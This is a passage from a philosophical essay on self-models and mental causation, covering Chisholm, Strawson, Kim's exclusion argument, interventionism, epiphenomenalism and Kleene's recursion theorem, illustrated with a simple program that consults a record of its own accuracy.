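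If the Active Self were the source of our motives, people who lost the sense of having one should stop doing things. Byrnes cites a report by Martin (2020) on people who say that after long meditation they have no sense of agency and simply watch life unfold. Many of them were energetically writing books or pursuing tenure. This is some evidence for Byrnes's view that our motives don't come from the Active Self, although it relies on what people say about their own minds, and someone who believes in a separate self could reply that these people still had one without noticing it. Byrnes still thinks self-models affect what people are motivated to do, because they change which ideas bring others to mind.

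These explanations don't prove that there is no separate self. If they are right, we would believe in one whether or not it existed, so our belief is poor evidence for it. The explanations are also largely conjecture, and they differ about the cause. Minsky mentions a resentment of control, Metzinger a lack of information, and Byrnes a habit of prediction. All three may contribute. The psychologist Daniel Wegner makes the related claim that conscious will is an illusion, but his argument draws on experiments.

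### Arguments for an irreducible agent

Some philosophers willingly accept the second half of the dilemma. Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, argues from responsibility. If a man is responsible for shooting someone, then it was up to him whether to shoot. If some earlier event caused the shooting, it wasn't up to him, even if the event was one of his own desires, unless he was responsible for having that desire. If nothing caused the shooting, it wasn't up to him either. The remaining possibility is that the man himself, rather than some event in him, caused it, which philosophers call agent causation. When we act this way, Chisholm says, each of us is "a prime mover unmoved".

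Chisholm borrows an example from Aristotle, in which a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff and a man moves the hand. Muscles and nerves come between the man and his hand, so in Chisholm's version the man directly causes some event in his brain, which then moves the hand through ordinary causes. One might object that people do nothing to their brains and may not even know that they have them. Chisholm answers that we make many things happen without knowing it, as when a man who picks up a staff also moves air particles and shadows.

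Chisholm takes another objection more seriously. If nothing happens in the agent to bring about the brain event, it is hard to see how "the agent caused it" differs from "it just happened". He replies that the difference is just that in one case the agent caused it. He adds that ordinary causation is no clearer, since we can also ask what "A caused B" adds to "A happened and then B happened".

This reply is less even-handed than it looks. We can often check an ordinary cause by preventing A and seeing whether B still happens. An agent who is always present and never changes can't explain why the brain event happened at noon and not at one o'clock. It is also unclear how self-awareness would help such an agent. We wanted to say that the woman writes down names because she noticed that she forgets them. If her noticing causes her to write, then by Chisholm's standard the writing may not be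 up to her. Otherwise, we need another account of what the noticing contributed. Chisholm allows that motives can "incline without necessitating", but his account of this concerns temptations that a man could resist acting on but can't bring himself to prevent. It would have to be extended to cover her case.

Later versions of the view are more accommodating. *Agent causation* describes people as "not wholly moved movers" and argues that such agents are consistent with what we know about nature. *An Agent-Causal View of Free Will* allows earlier events to make a free action more or less probable, while the agent still makes an irreducible contribution. A woman's knowledge of her bad memory could then be one influence on her, but it could influence her without the extra agent, which the view adds to secure free will. Chisholm eventually gave up the claim that causation by agents is irreducible,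 and in 1995 he described it as a kind of causation by events.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow has a different reason for believing in something extra. In October 2025 he wrote that memory, perception, reasoning and learning are largely computational. But he wrote that computational theories of consciousness and free will, such as Manuel and Lenore Blum's, capture only the properties we attribute to these things, not the things themselves. He thinks he has some inner capacity to reason about himself, which he calls a soul for lack of a better word. He draws on Descartes, who could be certain that he existed because he was thinking. Fortnow argues that a computation and its execution are both mathematical objects, and that a mathematical object could not work out that it exists.

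He is right that a program's text can't establish that anyone is running it. If we write out every step of an execution on paper, the step "I exist" can appear even if the program never runs. But a run on hardware is a physical event, and if a system really does reason its way to "I exist", it is right. Likewise, a character in a novel can think "I exist" and be wrong, but this doesn't show that Descartes was wrong to conclude that he existed. The argument therefore distinguishes real thinkers from described ones, but gives no reason to treat souls and running programs differently.

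Fortnow admits that he can't prove he has a soul or explain how it would interact with his brain. His case seems stronger when he talks about need. A baby may cry because it needs someone to hold it, and he can imagine a computer doing the equivalent of crying without having the need. If he means a felt need, his objection is about phenomenal consciousness, and an example of a program that uses information about itself won't answer it. If he means that reasoning about oneself takes a soul, he needs to say which step in that reasoning a program could not carry out.

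### Influence without ultimate authorship

Galen Strawson's argument against ultimate moral responsibility might also seem to threaten self-influence. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Strawson (1994) argues that people act as they do because of the way they are. To be ultimately responsible for an action, someone would therefore have to be responsible for the way she is, at least mentally, and for that she would have to have chosen to be that way. But she could only have made that choice based on preferences and values she already had, and she would have to have chosen those too, based on still earlier ones. She would need to have completed an infinite series of choices, which is impossible. Chance doesn't help, because nobody is responsible for a random event.

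Strawson uses "ultimate responsibility" to mean the kind of responsibility for which it would at least make sense that someone could justly go to heaven or hell for what she did. Other philosophers doubt his claim that we must have created ourselves to be responsible. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts this condition.

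Whoever is right about that, the argument does not rule out influence. Strawson says that people can change the way they are in certain respects, and he repeats in a later essay, *The Bounds of Freedom*, that someone can try to change herself and succeed. But he argues that what she tries to change, how she goes about it and how well it works all depend on how she already was. The regress is vicious for authorship because each choice would require an earlier one, but influence has no such requirement. The answer-or-ask program didn't choose to be a program that consults its record, yet the record still changes what it does.

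Many people feel that being fully aware of themselves as they weigh up a choice is enough to make them ultimately responsible, however they came to be the way they are. Strawson thinks this is a mistake, because how they weigh up the choice also depends on features they did not ultimately choose. He grants that the feeling persists despite the argument, and he expects it to continue in everyday life.

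Strawson also considers a self that stands apart from a person's character, looks over her desires and beliefs, and then decides. This self is very close to the outsider in the dilemma. He replies that it would decide as it does because of the way *it* is, or else partly by chance, and that it didn't create itself either. So even if people had such a second self, it would not give them the ultimate authorship that makes the idea attractive.

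## Whether the self-model causes anything or only its physical carrier does

The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, compared the consciousness of animals to the steam whistle of a locomotive. The engine sounds the whistle, but the whistle has no influence on the engine. Similarly, he thought that changes in the brain produce feelings and desires, but that feelings and desires don't cause movements. He extended this to people, arguing that when a woman decides to stand up, her feeling of deciding is only a "symbol" of the brain state that makes her stand.

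Huxley's evidence came from animals and people who seemed to act without being conscious. A frog that had lost part of its brain would still avoid a book in the way of its jump. A man with a brain injury, whom Huxley calls F., had spells in which he saw the match in his own hand but no other match. Huxley admitted that he could not prove F. was unconscious then. Even if F. and the frog felt nothing, consciousness might still have effects on other occasions.

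Huxley also held that each sensory impression leaves a record in the brain's structure, and that these records are the physical basis of memory. So in his comparison the records are part of the engine, and only the feelings are like the whistle. The answer-or-ask program's record of 60% is a stored figure, not a feeling, so his argument does not apply to it, though a more recent one does.

### Kim's exclusion argument

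The best-known version of this argument comes from the Korean-American philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Based on the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, it runs as follows:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, meaning one that is enough to bring it about.
2. Mental states supervene on physical states but are not identical to them.
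3. An event cannot have two sufficient causes at the same time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination.
4. Actions are not regularly overdetermined by a mental and a physical cause.
5. So mental states do not cause actions.

Overdetermination happens when two independent processes cause the same effect, as when a house burns down because someone drops a lit match in the rubbish just as lightning strikes the roof. A mental state is not independent of the brain state it supervenes on, so the two are not like the match and the lightning. The words "at the same time" in step 3 allow for chains, in which one thing causes a second and the second causes a third. But a mental state and its physical base occur together, so they don't form a chain.

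Philosophers support step 1 by citing the conservation of energy and neuroscience's success in tracing behaviour to brain activity. They usually support step 2 by arguing that different physical states can realise the same mental state. For example, humans and sharks can both hunger for fish, although different things happen in their brains.

According to Mendola's summary in *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument* (2022), Kim argued that if physicalism is true, mental properties have effects only when they are identical to physical ones. Kim did not conclude that minds do nothing. He was arguing against the popular view that the mind is a cause and depends wholly on the physical, yet is distinct from it.

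The argument seems to apply equally to the answer-or-ask program. When the program asks for help, its request is a pattern of voltages, and earlier voltages in the circuit were enough to produce that pattern. The figure of 60% supervenes on the charges in memory, since nobody can change the figure without changing some of the charges. But the figure doesn't seem to be identical to the charges, because a magnetic disk could store it too. So the charges cause the request and the figure causes nothing. Saying that the figure causes only some other high-level state, such as the program's estimate that answering is worth −0.2 points, would not avoid this conclusion. *Review of Kim* reports that Kim argued in a similar way against effects of one mental state on another.

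The argument may also imply that voltages have no effects, since a voltage is itself a summary of what a huge number of electrons are doing. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2024), in *Mental causation in a physical world*, cite the philosopher Thomas Bontly's objection that, by Kim's reasoning, only the properties of fundamental particles would have effects. Kim answered that the argument compares two properties of the same object, and that a large object can have powers that its parts lack. For example, a ten-kilogram weight can tip a scale that none of its atoms could tip. This answer may allow voltages to have effects, but it doesn't do the same for the record, because the figure and the charges are both properties of the same piece of memory.

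### Whether the record is the voltages

This particular record may just be some charges in this particular chip, as a wave is some water moving up and down. If so, the record and the charges are the same thing, and if the charges cause the request, the record does too.

This is convincing for one record at one time. It's harder to say what records of 60% are in general, since one may be charges in a chip and another magnetised spots on a disk. Kim proposed defining a mental state by the job it does, finding whatever does that job in the creature at hand, and treating that as the cause of the effects. Each record of 60% would then have effects, but the records would have nothing physical in common to explain why they all lead to a request for help.

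Even with a single record, we can ask which of its features has effects. Fred Dretske pointed out that a soprano's singing may shatter a glass, but the meaning of her words does not help break it. A critic could likewise say that the charges in memory have their effects because of their voltages, not because they stand for 60%.

The comparison with the soprano doesn't fit the program. If she sang different words at the same pitch and volume, the glass would still break. But the program would act differently if its memory held 80% instead of 60%, and it would act the same if a different kind of memory held 60%. Whether this makes the figure a cause depends on what counts as a cause.

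### How specific a cause should be

Stephen Yablo's 1992 paper *Mental Causation* has an example about Sophie, a pigeon that pecks at red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet triangle and she pecks. Its being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but we wouldn't conclude that its being red had no effect. Scarlet is a way of being red, so treating one as a cause doesn't rule out the other.

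Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates. On a popular reading of Yablo's argument, given by Jens Harbecke, the first premise is that a determinable and its determinates do not compete for causal influence. The second is that mental properties and the physical properties they supervene on are related as determinable and determinate. The argument concludes that mental properties do not compete with those physical properties for causal influence. Menzies, in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, describes the second premise more cautiously, as the claim that the relation between mental and physical properties is at least analogous to the one between red and scarlet.

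Yablo also proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning just specific enough to bring it about. Scarlet is too specific to be the proportional cause of the pecking, because Sophie would also have pecked at crimson, and having a colour is too general, because she ignores blue.

The exact voltages are too specific to be the proportional cause of the program's asking, because slightly higher ones would have stored the same figure. The fact that the program has a record is too general, because with a record of 80% it answers instead of asking. Even the figure of 60% is too specific, since the program would also have asked at 50%. The proportional cause is that the record was below two-thirds. This is still a fact about the record, and many different arrangements of charges could make it true.

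Proportionality is more plausible as a guide to which cause is most worth mentioning than as a test of what counts as a cause. If only proportional causes were causes, we would have to deny that a record of 60% made the program ask, or that a scarlet triangle's being scarlet made Sophie peck. But if proportionality is only a guide, the voltages are a cause too, and Yablo still needs the claim that they don't compete with the record.

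Harbecke reports that several philosophers reject that claim even for determinables and determinates. The program is probably not a case of this kind either. Scarlet and crimson are different reds because they differ in colour. Charges and magnetised spots are not different sorts of 60%, because their differences have nothing to do with the number. Still, in this chip, having those charges in memory is enough to have a record of 60%, so it is hard to see how the charges could prevent the record from causing anything.

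### Changing the figure and changing the hardware

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that, roughly, one factor causes another if intervening on the first would change the second while we hold other relevant factors fixed. This view is called interventionism.

An engineer could test this on the answer-or-ask program. She changes only the figure, from 60% to 80%, and the program answers instead of asking for help. Then she restores the 60% but has the program read it from a magnetic disk. The program asks for help again, even though the physical carrier is different. So what the program does depends on the figure and not on the kind of hardware that stores it.

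She can also test whether it matters that the record is *about* the program. Suppose she gives it ten easy questions at the start and it gets eight right, when it would have got six right on harder ones. The program records 80% and answers the next question. Its past performance has affected its present choice through the record. If she had typed in 80% herself, the program would have made the same choice based on a false record.

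Huxley's whistle fails this test, because blocking it would not stop the train. (A real whistle uses up a little steam, so his example isn't perfect.)

Christian List and Peter Menzies reach a more surprising result in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). For them, a cause is something that makes a difference, so that the effect would occur if the cause did and would not occur otherwise. A record below two-thirds makes a difference, since without it the program would have answered. The exact voltages do not, because if they had been slightly different, the memory would still have held 60% and the program would still have asked. In this case, the record therefore excludes the exact voltages as a cause of the program's asking.

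This result depends on how the machine works. If the slightest change in any voltage would have pushed the record above two-thirds, the exact voltages would also make a difference, and both the record and the voltages would be causes.

Kim thought that a cause produces its effect, and producing an effect is not the same as making a difference to it. If a gardener forgets to water a plant, his forgetting makes a difference to whether it dies, but it doesn't act on the plant. The charges in memory do act on the next transistor, whatever would have happened if they had been slightly different. So the two sides partly disagree about what "cause" means. *Exclusion Excluded* describes a robust debate over whether an interventionist is entitled to reject step 3 of Kim's argument.

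*Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2025) argues that physics does not settle this in Kim's favour. Physical laws describe how the state of a system changes over time, but they don't label some quantities as causes and others as effects. Physics may therefore show that each physical state fixes the next one. Step 1 is the stronger claim that physical events have sufficient physical *causes*, and we need a theory of causation to get from one claim to the other.

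### Whether anyone can change the record alone

Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that nobody can properly run the interventionist test on something that supervenes. To find out whether the record causes the request, we should change the record and hold the other possible causes fixed, including the charges in memory. But changing the figure means changing at least some of the charges, so when the engineer replaced 60% with 80%, she changed both the record and the charges. Perhaps only the charges caused the request. If interventionism requires a change in the record alone, it seems to lead to Kim's conclusion by a different argument.

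Woodward answered in 2015 that we should relax the requirement. We should hold fixed anything that could vary separately from the record, such as the question and the scoring rule, but not the record's physical base. Requiring that too seems unreasonable, since we accept that heating a gas can burst its sealed container even though nobody can heat the gas while keeping the motion of every molecule the same.

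Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) object in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* that Woodward relaxes the requirement just so that supervening states can count as causes. A related worry is that the relaxed test would give the same results whether the record helped to cause the request or only accompanied the charges that caused it.

The worry is correct. No experiment could show that the record has an effect beyond that of the charges that store it. But a record can still fail the relaxed test, as the program's record does when wrong answers carry no penalty.

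The test also goes wrong if the same record can come about in different ways that have different effects. If the program always asks for help until it has given twenty answers, a record of 80% leads to a request after five answers but not after 1,000. Changing the record to 80% then has no definite result unless we also specify the number of answers. Woodward discusses the same problem with total cholesterol, which includes one kind that is bad for the heart and another that doctors have thought protective. The effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up.

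The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* says that philosophical difficulties tend to overshadow the experimental evidence on whether mental states have effects. If Woodward is right, experiments that change what people or artificial networks register about themselves can show that this information affects what they do. The experiments can't show that the information has an effect beyond that of its physical carrier, but physicalists don't claim that it does.

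### Patterns that push their parts around

The careenium in the title of Hofstadter's 1982 dialogue is an imaginary table full of tiny marbles. He describes it again in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). Some marbles stick together in clusters, which serve as symbols because they change in ways that reflect what happens outside the table. Someone who looks closely sees only marbles bumping into each other. If she steps back and speeds up the scene, the individual marbles blur, and the clusters seem to interact with one another and push the marbles around.

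Hofstadter borrowed from Roger Sperry the question of whether mental events drive physical ones or the reverse. Sperry compared mental events to a wheel rolling downhill, which carries its molecules along with it. The wheel's shape helps explain why a molecule in the rim follows the path it does, but gravity, the ground and the forces between neighbouring molecules are enough to determine that path. Anyone who listed the position of every molecule would already have specified the wheel's shape, even without saying it was round.

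Hofstadter also imagines a network of dominoes that calculates whether 641 is prime. One domino will fall only if the network finds a divisor. It stays up, and an onlooker asks why. "Because 641 is prime" is a much more helpful answer than "because the domino next to it never fell", which is true but raises the same question about that domino. The first answer also explains why the corresponding domino would stay up in any other network that did the calculation correctly.

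However, the fact that 641 is prime does not push on anything, and nobody can intervene on it. We can only change the number that the network tests. If we set up the network to test 642 instead, the domino will fall. So we could call the choice of 641 a cause, and we can infer what that choice leads to from the fact that 641 is prime.

Hofstadter's examples therefore seem to add a level of description, not an extra force. Patterns never push their parts in the sense of supplying a force that the parts do not supply, but they often do in the sense that a different pattern would have made the parts behave differently. For example, when the engineer changes the record to 80%, different transistors switch. The high-level description also shows which changes matter, which would be very hard to work out from a list of voltages.

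### A higher level with laws of its own

Ohmura and colleagues make the stronger claim that a higher level can follow its own laws and act on its physical base through feedback, without breaking any physical law.

They begin by explaining why a higher level usually seems idle. Let x be the state of some neurons and synapses, v the state of everything else, and X a higher-level property that x fixes, so that X = b(x). Even if X appears in the law for what happens next, we can replace it:

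next state = p(x, v, X) = p(x, v, b(x))

The right-hand side depends only on x and v. They conclude that X is an epiphenomenon.

Their solution needs several higher-level items, each a numbered mathematical function that a neural network computes. A list of these numbers, which they call an index sequence, specifies which functions to combine and in what order. For example, the lists [1, 2] and [2, 1] together define the equation X₁X₂ = X₂X₁, which is true if the two functions give the same result in either order. If they don't, the difference is an error, and the system adjusts its synapses to reduce it. A separate law changes the lists from time to time, which gives the system new targets. They say this law plays the role of the "I" that starts an action, and they offer it as a scientific version of agent causation.

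Their crucial claim is that the index sequence does not supervene on the base. All the synapses in the two networks can stay the same while a list changes from [1, 2] to [2, 1]. We could then intervene on the list without directly changing the base, so Baumgartner's objection would not apply.

An earlier simulation by Ohmura and Kuniyoshi demonstrates the feedback. They trained networks to turn one picture of a coloured letter into another through two operations, each replacing some of the picture's features. In one condition, they added a penalty when the order of the operations changed the result. The median error was 0.000176 with the penalty and 0.056 without it. This shows that such a target can change a network's connections, as training normally does. The circuits of an ordinary computer calculated every adjustment, so the result is not evidence of a cause beyond them.

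In a physical machine, the index sequence also has to be somewhere. Suppose a separate piece of memory stores it, and call the state of that memory z. The list can change without any change in the synapses, but it can't change without a change in z. It escapes supervenience only because Ohmura and colleagues did not count z as part of the base. If we include z, then z fixes the list c, so that c = g(z), and the same replacement works again:

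next state = p(x, v, z, c) = p(x, v, z, g(z))

The right-hand side now contains only physical states. By their own test, the index sequence is an epiphenomenon.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi concede most of this in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*. They write that physical states represent the index sequence and determine how it changes, and that the model obeys physical determinism. They add that without a special notation for cause and effect, nobody could distinguish the model from an ordinary one-level system. In their 2026 paper, *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory*, a neural mechanism changes the lists.

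Ohmura and Kuniyoshi are inconsistent about Kim's argument. The paper with Carr calls it invalid, but elsewhere they say that they do not challenge it, because Kim considered a single higher-level state and their model has several. It is not clear why the number should matter. If the physical states of the memory and the synapses are enough to produce the next state, they are enough however many higher-level states they carry.

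The model also fits badly with a distinction in the 2024 paper, where Ohmura and Kuniyoshi want to explain how a whole can act on its own parts. They set aside cases in which one physical component controls another, such as a program in read-only memory that controls a processor. But a list in one piece of memory that controls synapses elsewhere seems to be such a case, as does the answer-or-ask program's record.

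Their test for an epiphenomenon is probably too strict. The motions of a room's molecules fix its temperature, so we could replace the temperature with a description of those motions in the same way, but thermostats respond to temperature. By Woodward's relaxed test, the index sequence is a cause because changing it changes the synapses. A plain record of 60% also passes that test, and it needs no independent laws.

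Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, take the milder view that whether a system has separate mental and physical levels depends on how we describe it. They also distinguish between changing the input to a rule and changing the rule. Raising the program's record changes an input, while removing the penalty for wrong answers changes the rule from 3p − 2 to p. Both changes affect what the program does, and a programmer can make either with ordinary tools.

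### Whether being conscious adds anything

A mental state may have effects even if its being conscious adds nothing to them. In *Consciousness and Its Function* (2008), Rosenthal argues that this is roughly how things are. Thirst and a belief that there is a tap in the kitchen make someone go there for water. On his view, they could do this even if she had no thoughts about them, so their being conscious is of little use.

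But on Rosenthal's theory, the thought that makes her thirst conscious is a further state that can have its own effects, such as leading her to tell a friend that she is thirsty or to bring a bottle next time. Rosenthal can accept this and still doubt that such effects are important enough to explain why we have conscious states. Experiments are needed to find out how important they are, and the answer may differ between thirst and doubts about one's own memory. A state can also be useful for self-monitoring without being conscious. The program can use its record of its own answers to monitor them even if it is not conscious of anything.

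Chalmers's zombie argument is about experience itself. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he asks us to imagine a zombie, a creature that is physically identical to a person, and so pulls its hand away from a flame and says that the burn hurts, but has no experience. Chalmers argues that we can coherently conceive of zombies and that they are therefore possible. Physicalism would then be false, because the physical facts would not fix whether anyone has experiences. Some critics deny that we can really conceive of zombies. Others say that we can conceive of impossible things, as people once did when they imagined that water was not H₂O.

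The zombie argument gives us no reason to think that self-models do nothing. A zombie lacks experience but does everything its conscious twin does, so if zombies are possible, experience may seem to have no effects. But the zombie still has all of its twin's functional awareness. If a woman notices that she forgets names and starts writing them down, her zombie twin does too, because its brain contains the same information about its lapses and uses it in the same way. If someone erased that information from both brains, both would stop writing names down.

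Kim also treated experience separately. According to Closer to Truth's *Kim's Supervenience*, he thought we cannot define felt qualities by what they do. He therefore couldn't defend mental causation for these qualities by his usual method, which was to find the physical state that does a mental state's job. He came to accept a kind of dualism about them but argued that the result was still "something near enough" to physicalism.

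A common reply to epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects, is that we talk about experience. People write books about what pain is like. If the feeling of pain has no effects, it did not help cause those books, and the people who wrote them would have written the same words if they had never felt anything. Ohmura and colleagues mention a version of this reply from Dennett, who argued that if epiphenomenalism were correct, we could not speak meaningfully about mental properties.

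An epiphenomenalist can answer that the same brain event causes both the pain and the remark about it. Similarly, a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, although neither causes the other, because low pressure causes both. But a zombie's brain would produce the same remark without any pain, so the speaker can't know from the remark alone that she is not a zombie. Chalmers thinks she knows this because having an experience gives her direct evidence of it, whether or not the experience causes her belief. This may explain how she knows, but epiphenomenalism still has the very strange consequence that the pain plays no part in making her say "this hurts".

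A physicalist can say that the pain is a brain process that causes the remark, but she then has to explain why the process feels like anything. A report of functional awareness does not raise this problem. If the answer-or-ask program prints its record of 60%, the figure in its memory is one cause of the printout, in the same sense that it is a cause of the request for help.

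## What mathematics proves about programs that know their own text

The answer-or-ask program's only information about itself is a record of how often it is right. To have information about all of its own rules, it seems that it would have to contain a complete description of itself. That description would be part of the program, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on. This suggests that only an infinitely long program could contain a complete description of itself.

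Engineers run into a version of this problem. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, considers two computers, A and B, that exchange confidential data. Before sending anything, each has to check that the other is running the right software by comparing a short fingerprint of the other's code with the fingerprint it expects. The obvious method is to write B's fingerprint into A's code and A's fingerprint into B's. But adding B's fingerprint to A's code changes A's fingerprint. Correcting the copy in B then changes B's fingerprint, so the copy in A has to be corrected too, and the corrections never end.

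To know its own text, a program only has to be able to produce it, not contain a complete copy of it. No finite text can contain a complete copy of itself and anything else, because the copy alone would be as long as the whole text.

### A text that reproduces itself

An ordinary English instruction can do this:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

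Someone who follows the instruction prints ten words and then the same ten words in quotation marks, which together make up the whole instruction.

The instruction has two parts, a command and a quotation of that command. The quotation does not contain a further quotation of itself, so the regress stops there. The description is complete even though nothing in the text describes the second part. The second part is just the first part in quotation marks, so anyone who has the first can produce the second.

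A quine is a program that prints its own text. The mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea in his design for a machine that builds copies of itself. Living cells do something similar. They use their DNA as instructions for making proteins and also copy it for the next generation.

A text can do more with itself than print itself:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks, then count the words written: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks, then count the words written:"

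Anyone who follows this instruction gets 30, the number of words in the instruction. A note that read "The answer is 30" would give the same result, but only the instruction derives it from its own text. If we insert the word "carefully" before "count" in both parts, the word count and the answer both become 32. If we insert it only in the first part, the instruction has 31 words but the answer is still 30, which shows that the quotation, like any other self-model, can be wrong.

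### Kleene's recursion theorem

The American mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this trick works for programs in general. If a programmer can write a program that does something with a text supplied as an extra input, Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that another program does the same thing with its own text, without needing it as an input.

To put this in symbols, we can treat each program's text as a number, which is how computers store text anyway. Let φₑ(x) be the output of the program with text e when its input is x. For every computable function f of two inputs, there is a text e such that

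φₑ(x) = f(e, x) for every input x.

Here f can be any rule by which a computer could turn a text and an input into an output. On the left, e is the program that runs, and on the right, it is a piece of information that the program uses. (If the calculation of f(e, x) never finishes, then neither does the program.)

The proof follows the two-part instruction. Let s(p, q) be the text we get by taking the program p, which needs two inputs, and writing q into it as the first one. This is a simple editing job, and running s(p, q) on x is the same as running p on q and x. Now let p be a program that takes q and x and calculates f(s(q, q), x). Finally, write p into itself, so that e = s(p, p). Then

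φₑ(x) = φₚ(p, x) = f(s(p, p), x) = f(e, x).

The program p plays the part of the command in the English example, and writing p into itself is like adding the quotation.

The theorem also holds for groups of programs that need one another's texts, and Imamura uses this to solve the fingerprint problem. Every program in the group carries the same block of data, from which it can rebuild any member's text exactly. Program A can therefore rebuild B's text and calculate its fingerprint when needed, instead of storing the fingerprint. Imamura wrote a tool that generates such programs and tested it on working systems. In one test, each computer also had to turn the other's text into finished software before calculating the fingerprint, which took about 100 times as long as fingerprinting the text alone.

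### What a program can do with its own text

Any program can therefore include the instruction "obtain my own text and use it". The answer-or-ask program could read in its text how many points it loses for a wrong answer, calculate that its break-even point is two-thirds, and report this to its user. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) informally describes such a program as one that "knows its own index", where the index is its text.

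A program's knowledge of its own text comes closer to functional awareness than the record of right answers did, because the program can use its text in any reasoning, report or decision that a computer can carry out, while the record entered into only one calculation. But the text leaves out a lot. For example, it includes the rule for consulting the record but not the record's current value, which changes as the program runs. The text may also be a poor guide to behaviour, just as a woman could not learn from a printout of her DNA that she forgets names.

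The computer scientist John Case has studied the uses of this kind of self-knowledge. In *Machine Self-Reference*, he describes a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror and a board. The robot sees its whole program in the mirror and copies it onto the board. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot does not need to contain an endless series of copies. Its designers can build it to do anything with the copy that a computer can do.

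Case treats self-reference as a control structure, a way of arranging what a program does and when. The most familiar control structure is if-then-else, as in "if the record is below two-thirds, ask for help, else answer". He reports a result by his student Jim Royer that neither self-reference nor if-then-else is enough to build the other, but together they are enough to build any control structure. Case calls self-knowing and decision-branching complementary. The answer-or-ask program is a rough illustration because its record would have no effect without a branch that checks it, although the program uses a record rather than its own text.

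### The program that does the opposite

A program that has its own text might seem able to work out everything it will do. Suppose someone offers us a predictor, a program that reads any program's text and says whether that program will output "yes" or "no". By Kleene's theorem, we can write a program that does the following:

1. Obtain my own text.
2. Ask the predictor what a program with this text will output.
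3. Output the other answer.

The program outputs the opposite of whatever the predictor answers, "no" for "yes" and "yes" for "no", so a predictor that always gives an answer is wrong about this program. A faster or more intelligent predictor would also be wrong, because step 3 would still reverse its answer. Svozil's *Undecidability everywhere?* uses the same kind of argument for Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever finish.

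A predictor can avoid the mistake by not answering, but then the program waits at step 2 forever. This happens if the predictor works by running the program, because the program consults the predictor, which runs the program again, and so on. McDermott's robot, which tried to predict itself by reading its own program, has the same problem and may never finish even though it has the whole text.

The argument shows that every predictor fails on some program, but not that there is one program no predictor can get right. Since the first predictor always answers, a second one could run the contrary program to the end and report the result correctly. A different contrary program, which calls the second predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts, would then make that prediction wrong.

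Many programs can predict their own output. A program that always prints "yes" can read its own text and correctly conclude that it will print "yes". The answer-or-ask program can do its usual calculation and report that it is going to ask for help, though by then it has done nearly all the computation needed to decide.

Kleene's theorem holds even for the contrary program. Let f be the rule "run the program with this text and output the opposite". The theorem guarantees a program that follows this rule. Any output it gave would have to be the opposite of itself, but it gives none, because it keeps running itself forever. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) derives both Kleene's theorem and the impossibility results from a single pattern of argument, in which something is applied to its own description. This pattern can produce a useful program, but it would produce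 a contradiction if every program had to finish with an answer.

In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into a design for a laboratory device. A predictor reads a full description of the experiment and must forecast, by a deadline, which of two detectors a single photon will reach. A controller then adjusts the apparatus to send the photon to the other detector. The device would use quantum optics, but Wani and colleagues stress that the prediction fails because of self-reference, not quantum randomness, and that ordinary computing would be enough to produce the same failure.

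Their remedy is to stop a forecast about a run from influencing that run. Engineers can still use the forecast to set up later runs. Self-monitoring often works like this. For example, the answer-or-ask program's record of past answers can change its next choice without creating a paradox, because the record contains no claim about that choice.

Having its own text therefore doesn't guarantee that a program can foresee what it will do. The contrary program has its complete text, and the predictor it relies on still gets its output wrong. The program is nonetheless deterministic, since with the same predictor it will produce the same output every time. Determinism means that the rules and the present state allow only one next step, whether or not a particular predictor can work out that step and report it in time.

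### Predicting a world from inside it

In 1950, Karl Popper used the limits of self-prediction to argue that the physical world is not deterministic, even without quantum mechanics. One of his arguments relied on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that a consistent set of rules for arithmetic cannot settle every question, including whether those rules are consistent. Popper inferred that a calculating machine could not predict whether it would later be able to answer such a question about its own information. The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers object that we could build a machine that responds to mathematical questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

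Popper argued against "scientific determinism", which he defined as the doctrine that we can in principle predict the future state of any closed physical system. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) says he confused determinism with prediction, which is a little unfair if he was only defining a term. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) explains that he was thinking of predicting machines that are themselves physical, and it is reasonable to ask what such machines can do. According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), he also held that a theory such as Newton's can look deterministic even if the world is not. But Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, reports that he concluded that the universe as a whole is indeterministic. That does not follow, for the same reason that the contrary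 program can be deterministic.

Peter Landsberg and David Evans reached a similar problem more simply in *Free will in a mechanistic universe?* (1970), part of a debate about the neuroscientist Donald MacKay's views on choice. They described predictions that fail because the system being predicted learns of them and does the opposite. The system need not be human. They noted that a computer could easily do this by outputting 1 when its input is 0 and 0 when its input is 1.

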